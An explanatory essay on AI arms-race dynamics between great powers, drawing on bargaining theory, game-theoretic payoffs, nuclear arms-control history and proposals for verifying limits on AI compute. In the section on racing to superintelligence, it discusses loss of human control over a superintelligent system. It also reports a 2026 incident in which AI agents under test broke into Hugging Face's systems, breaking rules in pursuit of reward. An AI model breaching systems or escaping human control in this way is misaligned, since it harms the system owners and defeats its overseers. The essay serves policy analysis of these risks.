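# Can Great Powers Agree Not to Race for AI Dominance? Bargains, Treaties and Shared Norms

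## Why rivals may race even when both would gain from restraint

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up AI development mainly because they fear that a rival will gain power over them first. The main competitors are the United States and China. Each fears that the other will gain strategic dominance, an advantage large enough to impose its will on its rivals. The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks, though people disagree about whether AI would bring dominance.

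Companies also race to build AI, using the same chips and engineers, but losing can be more dangerous for a state. A company that comes second loses sales, but it can license the winner's product, hire the winner's staff or try again next year, and courts enforce the contracts both firms sign. A state that comes second in a race for dominance may lose the power to refuse the winner's later demands, and there is no court above states to hear its appeal. The motives differ too, because firms would compete for profit even if they had nothing to fear from one another, whereas an arms race driven by fear should slacken once the fear goes. An agreement that removed the fear could therefore in principle end the race, which raises the question of why states find such agreements so hard to reach.

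### The security dilemma

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, gave the classic account of how states that want only to be safe end up competing. States live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority exists to enforce agreements between them. Each has to protect itself, but many of the steps it can take make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The others respond with steps of their own, the first state sees these as proof that it was right to worry, and the rivalry escalates. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of the argument, stresses that this spiral can occur even between states whose goals are fundamentally compatible.

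Jervis held that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. Geography and technology influence both conditions. AI looks like a hard case, unlike a fortress, because a system that finds flaws in software can help its owner patch them or exploit a rival's, and an observer who counts data centres cannot tell which the owner intends.

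### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

The security dilemma explains why rivals arm but not why they fail to make a deal, and Fearon (1995) built his argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* on that gap. War brings losses to both sides, whoever wins. Two governments that foresee those losses could avoid them by agreeing to roughly the terms that fighting would have produced. The puzzle is why they ever fight. An arms race poses a milder form of the same puzzle, since rivals who finish it level have spent a great deal without gaining any advantage over each other.

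Fearon illustrates the point with two people who bargain over $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

In the general version, let the whole stake be worth 1, let *p* be state A's chance of winning a war, and let *c* and *d* be the losses that war would cause A and B. A can expect *p* − *c* from war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *d*. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A more than *p* − *c* and less than *p* + *d*. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is *c* + *d*, the total loss from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that leaders do not favor risk for its own sake and that the two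 sides can divide the stake. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually safe, because payments or concessions on other issues can divide a stake that looks indivisible.

It follows that "the stakes were too high" explains nothing by itself. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why governments miss the bargaining range.

One is private information. A state knows things about its forces and its resolve that its rival does not, and it has a motive to exaggerate them. Suppose both people in the $100 example feel certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy them both. They can't settle this just by talking, because neither has any reason to believe the other's boasts, and real proof can put the one who gives it at a disadvantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Most historians think Japan's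 government would have accepted a compromise, but it could hardly show the Russians how it planned to win without making itself less likely to win. A state that wants a rival to believe it leads in AI faces much the same problem, because the most persuasive evidence of its lead is also evidence the rival could copy.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Being more open with each other does not solve it. Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. In his model, both governments know everything about each other and their aims never change. The rising state would willingly promise moderation so that its rival leaves it alone while it is weak. Once strong, it will demand more, because its rival will then have to agree. The declining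 state can foresee this. If it fights, it does so more to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept than because it fears a later attack.

German leaders in 1914 had roughly this worry about Russia's growing military power. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that nobody would have bothered to propose it. He claims only that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

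*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a good reason not to explain every war by private information. As Britain learned more about Hitler in the 1930s, a settlement became less likely, when it should have become more likely if ignorance were the only obstacle. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. With AI, inspectors might show each side how far the other has got, which would help with bluffing, but it would not make either side safe from what the other could do a year later.

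Powell also worked out how fast a shift in power has to be before bargaining breaks down. Suppose B is rising. Let *W*(A) and *W*(B) be what each side could secure for itself by fighting now, *W*′(B) what B could secure by fighting one period later, *V* the total value of the stake over time, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining fails when

δ*W*′(B) − *W*(B) > *V* − *W*(A) − *W*(B).

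The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the part of the stake left after each state gets what it could take by force. As long as the shift is smaller than the surplus, B can give A enough to keep the peace. Powell shows that the same condition applies to first-strike advantages, because a state that negotiates when it could have struck gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

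He describes a separate mechanism that matters for any long race. Arming costs money every year, which can reduce the value of the peace it is meant to protect. A state may therefore come to prefer one dangerous attempt to remove a threat over paying indefinitely to deter it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, states A and B share a good worth 1 per period for three periods. Either can start a war in any period. A war lowers each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole good from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.5 in the first period but 0.1 from the second period on, because B's technology is about to mature. Both sides value the future as much as the present.

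If A fights now, it has an even chance of winning a good worth 3 and loses 0.1 to the war, so it expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. B expects the same. An equal split in all three periods would give each of them 1.5, so both prefer the split, and B promises it.

In period two, with two periods left, B gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 if it keeps its promise and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 if it fights. But B doesn't need to fight. A would now get only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so it will accept a total of 0.1, leaving B with 1.9. A can work this out in period one, so it has no reason to rely on B's promise.

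The most B can irrevocably give A is the whole good in period one, which is worth 1. A can expect another 0.1 afterwards, so peace yields A at most 1.1. A fights because fighting yields 1.4.

| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, if B could bind itself | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| War in period one | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Best peace for A when B cannot bind itself | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The figure of 1.1 depends on the assumption, as in Fearon's model, that the rising state dictates terms after the shift. Powell's bound allows A more, because it assumes only that B will never accept less than the 1.7 it could win by force. That leaves A up to 0.3 in the later periods and 1.3 overall, still less than the 1.4 it could get by fighting before the shift. Powell's condition leads to the same conclusion, because what B can secure by fighting rises by 0.3, from 1.4 to 1.7, which exceeds the bargaining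 surplus of 3 − 1.4 − 1.4 = 0.2.

Peace fails here because A's chance falls so quickly. Had it fallen only to 0.3, A could have counted on 0.5 from the last two periods. B could then have kept the peace by giving up the good in period one, and both would have ended with 1.5. B also has too little to offer early on, when it most needs to make concessions. In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note that a third party could in principle lend B, the rising state, the difference, but B cannot bind itself to repay the lender either.

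For a state that watches a rival close in on a decisive AI system, "fighting now" can mean an all-out effort to build the system first rather than a war. Like war, that effort is costly but offers a chance of keeping the prize. The model does not predict when any of this will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is largely a matter of chance. Fearon had already granted part of this, noting that anarchy and private information are always present and so cannot explain why one bargain fails and another holds.

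### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Why rivals race depends largely on what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a trust dilemma, usually called a stag hunt in game theory, each side prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself, and races only because it doubts that the other will. An outside observer would see two states racing in either case.

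Some illustrative payoffs show how small the difference between them is. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones.

| This state's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Racing, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *q* be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*q*. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so the state restrains itself if *q* is above 2/3. If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*q* + 2, which exceeds 4*q* for every possible *q*, so the state races even if it is certain that its rival will not.

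The only number that changed is the payoff for dominance, which is what a government thinks it would gain by being alone in front. Reassurance can help a lot if both governments put this payoff at 3, but not if both put it at 5. In that case, they need a deal that changes the payoffs by making it less rewarding to race alone or harder to get away with it.

The payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races also matters. If falling behind were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold in the trust dilemma would rise from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. Two states with no wish to dominate anyone could then race because each thought the other only 90 per cent likely to hold back. Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely in general when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and its absence does great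 harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

Fearon does not think a pure trust dilemma should trouble two governments for long, because they could talk if coordination were the only problem. In Baliga and Sjöström's more pessimistic version, each side is unsure what sort of rival it faces, and there is a small chance that the rival would attack regardless. Peaceable governments with little to lose by attacking then strike first, out of caution. This increases the danger to slightly more reluctant governments, which strike too, and under some assumptions this continues until everybody attacks, although all of them would have preferred peace. Talk and costly signals of good intent can help, but in general only a binding treaty removes the danger. Baliga and Sjöström's version seems closer to the AI case, because a government can learn roughly what a rival has built and still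 have little idea what that rival's leaders, or their successors, would do with a lead.

The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is repetition, since a state that expects to meet its rival again has a reason not to cheat today. But this works only if the cheated state can still retaliate. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live, the threat of retaliation deters neither, because the victim would be dead. Baliga and Sjöström add that patience makes the problem worse when the loser drops out for good, because the value of a permanent victory far outweighs the one-time losses from war. The AI race resembles the gunslingers' problem if it has a point beyond which the winner dominates, but ordinary reciprocity has a chance if leads keep changing hands.

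### Bargaining over the source of power

A serious objection to the whole account of preventive war is that B could give up some of its future strength if both sides can see that it will lead to a conflict neither wants. Fearon mentions this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) worked it out in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, two states bargain over both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. War then never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power between two states cannot be a sufficient explanation for war.

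In the three-period example, suppose B limits its forces so that A's chance of victory stays at 0.5. From period two onward, each side would get 0.9 by fighting and 1.0 from the equal split, so neither has a reason to break the deal. A limit on B's strength, if it lasts, therefore keeps the deal in place, which B's promise about how it would use its strength could not do.

States have made bargains of this kind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States accepted limits along with Britain, Japan, France and Italy, even though it was on course to overtake the British navy. It agreed to destroy 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux also cites the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, through which France and Germany placed two industries essential to war under a common authority.

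Chadefaux argues that such a bargain requires states to be able to hand over or limit the source of their strength, and they cannot hand over knowledge or experience. He thinks this is less damaging than it sounds, because intangible strengths matter mostly in combination with material ones, so limiting the material part can still hold down total power. States must also be able to adjust their strength in small steps. A first nuclear weapon changes a state's position all at once, so the state can only concede too much or too little. Economic growth is another obstacle, because the same resources often make a state both rich and strong; his example is China, which might not slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against all the others. Leaders must also reckon with voters, generals and successors. In 1930 a would-be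 assassin attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason.

AI does badly on much of this list because it is useful across the whole economy, much of it is know-how, and its military effects could arrive suddenly. But it also depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run it. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, so it is the closest equivalent to a battleship in this contest. Whether a limit on compute would reassure a nervous rival more than B's empty promise depends on verification, the means of checking that the other party is keeping an agreement.

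## Nuclear arms control since 1946: a failed plan and later limits

The first attempt to deny every government a decisive weapon came less than a year after Hiroshima. It failed over disagreements about who would disarm first and who would verify compliance. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. American officials knew this would not last. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945.

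### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, other countries would know well before it had a bomb. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

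The main dispute was over the order of steps. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, which meant sending foreigners into the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A convention would ban atomic weapons at once, and countries that had them would destroy them within three months after it took effect. Governments would work out inspection afterwards and punish their own offenders, and the veto would stay.

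If Moscow had accepted Baruch's sequence and Washington had then backed out halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and a survey of Soviet mines and industry that could have served as a target list, while the Soviet programme would have stood still. If Washington had accepted Gromyko's sequence and Moscow had kept working in secret, the Soviet Union could have ended up as the only nuclear power. Both plans had a commitment problem, because whichever side went first had to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to follow through.

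The commission approved the American plan in late December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. In 1947 Soviet diplomats offered periodic inspection of declared plants, which Western governments thought too weak to find hidden ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have given up the bomb on any terms then on offer. If they are right, the two governments faced something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a trust dilemma. But even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would have faced the sequencing problem.

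### Limits on things that satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their main nuclear forces until 1972. By then they had stopped aiming for zero, which made compliance much easier to check. Twenty hidden missiles could decide a war if no other state had any, but they give a state very little advantage over a rival with more than a thousand.

A breakout, meaning a secret advance in breach of an agreement, benefits the violator only if it changes the balance of power before the other side can detect it and respond. The agreements that worked mostly covered large objects that took years to build, or arsenals so big that a small breach hardly mattered. The first two came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of these was the ABM Treaty, which covered missiles designed to shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear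 Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What made cheating slow or minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, frozen for five years at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet on land, with separate ceilings at sea | Satellites | Silos took a year or more to build, submarines several |
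| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | The large radars took years to build |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the two sides destroyed 2,692 | Declarations, inspections, a permanent watch at one plant on each side | A usable force needed bases, crews and test flights |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Declarations, inspections, satellites, tracking of test flights | A few hidden warheads would barely change a balance of thousands |

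The 1972 agreements also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide the weapons covered by the limits from them. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989, with the radar still unfinished. The United States therefore had six years, which was ample time, to decide how to respond.

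SALT I also had a large gap. It limited launchers because satellites could detect them, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites could not detect. Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads, so the total number of warheads climbed steeply while both largely observed the treaty. Limiting the observable part of an arms race can push effort into parts that are hidden. Similarly, a cap on computing power would give AI developers a stronger motive to find algorithms that need less of it.

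### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow signed and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

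Satellites were little help in verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, because fermenters for vaccines look much like fermenters for weapons. The United States could still accept the treaty, having renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use. No leading state thinks AI has little military use. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss violations while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

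### US-Russian limits in late 2026

New START, the last in the line of treaties that began with SALT, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps. Russia also stopped exchanging the data that the treaty required, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), so in the treaty's last three years few of its verification measures were left to check compliance with the caps.

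Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear rival no longer made sense and that New START had ignored Russia's shorter-range weapons. China declined to join because the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads. DiNanno's objection to a treaty with only one rival is an example of the third-party problem that Chadefaux described.

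Little had changed by the autumn. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up the offer and that Moscow saw no point in making new ones. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, but noted that Xi had left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

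The three presidents also repeated the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which has been a poor predictor of what states do next. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, reaffirmed it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

Sceptics of arms control think its whole record is worse than its defenders admit. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider essential to their aims, and that Washington avoids confronting breaches to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not leave the treaty until 2019. Leaving also freed Russia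 from the limit it had broken, so the penalty was weak. Even if a government can detect cheating through good verification, it still needs a response that hurts the cheat more than it hurts itself.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons because of the security cost of transparency, the harm a state suffers when inspection reveals more than its compliance. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they point out, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors in.

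In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches and can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, A gives B better terms and B refrains from arming. If B cheats, it pays a cost *k* for a chance λ of getting the new weapon in that period. Success reveals itself, and A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

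Here *S* is the total the deal saves the two parties, *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

The faster a secret effort could succeed, the more reliably A must detect it. Take the invented values δ = 0.9, *S* = 2, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.09. If the effort has a 20 per cent chance of success per period, A needs to detect at least 31 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 40 per cent, A needs to detect at least 92 per cent. An AI project that could leap ahead within one inspection cycle would be nearer the second case.

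If A's own satellites and spies can detect enough to reassure it, no inspectors are needed. Otherwise B has to give A access, and the more B reveals, the better A would do in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least access that reassures A is no greater than the most that B can safely allow.

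Without this security risk, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. That holds even if B could gain a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly, because perfect monitoring leaves A no worse off than it would be without a deal. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm. But the argument assumes that the deal itself does not weaken either side's ability to respond. Gromyko's order of steps would have weakened the United States' ability to respond, and an AI pause that let a laggard catch up could weaken the leader's.

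Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Most American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003.

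Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see in the dockyards, but not armies or aircraft, which inspectors would have had to count. Britain opposed inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection.

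In two Cold War cases, talks failed at first and later talks succeeded. Talks on a freeze of missile forces failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and later realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, its negotiators asked for access to a single Soviet missile plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than anything an enemy could use.

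The pairs are the best evidence in the article because each compares the same rivals and roughly the same weapons under different means of verification. But other conditions also changed. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers by 1972, and Gorbachev came to power between the two INF rounds. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and American advantage in the ABM Treaty. These accounts help explain why governments wanted agreements, while Coe and Vaynman's account is more useful for explaining which of those agreements they could get.

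### Applying the nuclear record to AI

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic. He reviewed verification under nonproliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans, and found that the strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. But the sample of serious violations is small, and undiscovered breaches would not appear in the record.

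Earlier, weaker systems of international inspection repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites because the rules had inspectors concentrate on the sites that governments declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb undetected before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules. Drawing on this history, Baker advises governments to set up a limited inspection system for AI early, with powers they can extend quickly once the political will exists, and to develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the data and software on them. He thinks the remaining worries about secrecy would then be no worse than those that states accepted with nuclear weapons, when the two superpowers even told each other where their weapon bases were. He also thought in 2023 that states would tolerate less burden from AI checks than from nuclear ones, because they gave AI's dangers a low priority.

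Dasdan (2025) is much gloomier in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper published that December. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on all of them.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Inseparable |
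| Verification | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Reputation | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to negotiate | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Both, reinforcing each other |

Three of the eight rows rest largely on AI being useful both in the economy and in war, so the table does not give eight independent points against AI. Dasdan also treats chemical and biological weapons as observable because they need physical facilities. That is hard to reconcile with Biopreparat, and he himself cites the failure of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. The row on time is harder to dismiss. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a superpower détente built on AI arms control and draws parallels with the late 1950s and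 early 1960s, but ten years passed between the Cuban Missile Crisis and SALT I, and AI may not allow that long.

The better answer to Dasdan is that an agreement need not cover all of AI. Baker had already limited his case to training that uses industrial numbers of specialised chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise deals with rules for large-scale development and deployment. Projects of that size need big buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, and few organisations can afford them. They are therefore more like battleships or missile silos, which makes the case for an agreement considerably stronger in the rows on verification and entry barriers. The narrower scope doesn't change the problems of prestige or the lack of substitutes, and the economic motive may be strongest in these large projects.

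*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes instead to limit computing power only for military AI. This would leave civilian work alone, but an inspector would have to know what a system is for, and the same chips and models can serve both purposes. A limit based only on size avoids that question, as SALT did by counting silos rather than judging intentions.

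The case for limiting only the largest projects assumes that dangerous AI will continue to require them. Dasdan doubts that it will, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware required. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading reasoning systems with far cheaper training. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would already monitor training runs that 16 advanced chips could finish in about a week, and 16 chips are much easier to hide than a missile silo. Finished models are also far easier to copy than warheads, and McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that private companies hold much of the technology, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons themselves.

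Dasdan names events that would prove him wrong, including a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months in AI development by the major actors and a global cap on computing power that holds without defections.

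## The claim that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

An agreement to limit AI is easier to reach if winning the race would be bad for the winner too. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people can. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. It accepts the assumptions that advocates of a race make and works out what else would follow, without claiming that superintelligence is near or that it would be hard to control.

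### The premises and the three dangers

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give strategic dominance to the first state that builds it. That would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual gain or interfere before it became decisive. It would also require defeating nuclear deterrence, because a state cannot dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. The second assumption is that states understand all this and act rationally. The third is that they care most about their own survival and do not seek to expand, a view scholars call defensive realism.

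The first danger is war. If the United States starts such a project and China shares these beliefs, China can foresee losing its nuclear deterrent. Like Fearon's declining state, it may then consider a limited attack on data centres or chip plants less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this danger, and reject them all. China might not have grasped what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but foreign intelligence services can watch the power supplies, chips and researchers it would need. Or China might hold off attacking because it expects to win, but then the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety.

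Besides the three assumptions, this step requires Beijing to believe that an attack could do enough damage and that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's systems were rapidly improving themselves. Countries have risked nuclear war over a serious threat before, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

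The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer constrain the system even when it acted against their wishes. This danger is severe under the first assumption, because a system that can defeat any army can also defeat its makers. Its probability is harder to infer from that assumption. A sudden jump in ability leaves little time to find new methods of control when the old ones fail, and a race gives states a reason to move researchers from safety to speed. Both make loss of control more likely than in a slow, cooperative project, but it could still be unlikely. The risk became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of the incident as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

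The third danger is domestic. Whoever runs the system, whether a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state has over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Someone might design a superintelligence that refuses unconstitutional orders, but a secret, hurried project is a bad place to try. This argument is aimed at Americans who want to race in defence of democracy. It may carry less weight in Beijing, where leaders might welcome more central control unless they feared the people running the system.

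### From the dangers to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is again the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A state should therefore hold back if it thinks *q* is greater than 1/9. For this reason, they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

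The threshold is so low because the payoff for racing alone is only 2, and that figure depends on the third assumption. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing from dominance that it would not also get from mutual restraint, and racing exposes it to the three dangers. Advocates of racing often want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped in 2024 that democracies could turn military superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union collapsed. A government with that aim might value racing alone above mutual restraint, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma.

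### How racers trade safety for speed

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a state either races or does not. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, racers choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

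Suppose two teams both know that one leads by 0.3, and each thinks the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). The team behind has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution. The leader stays in front only if its precautions slow it by no more than its lead, so it sets *s* at 0.3 and there is a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* falls to 0.5, the team behind is less willing to risk disaster to win, so the leader can raise *s* to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

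Surprisingly, giving teams more information about their capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster, because the difference in capability will probably matter more than anything they could gain by cutting corners. If each knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it needs to cut corners to have a chance, and the average risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, the average risk is 42 per cent, because teams that discover they are nearly level give up almost all precautions.

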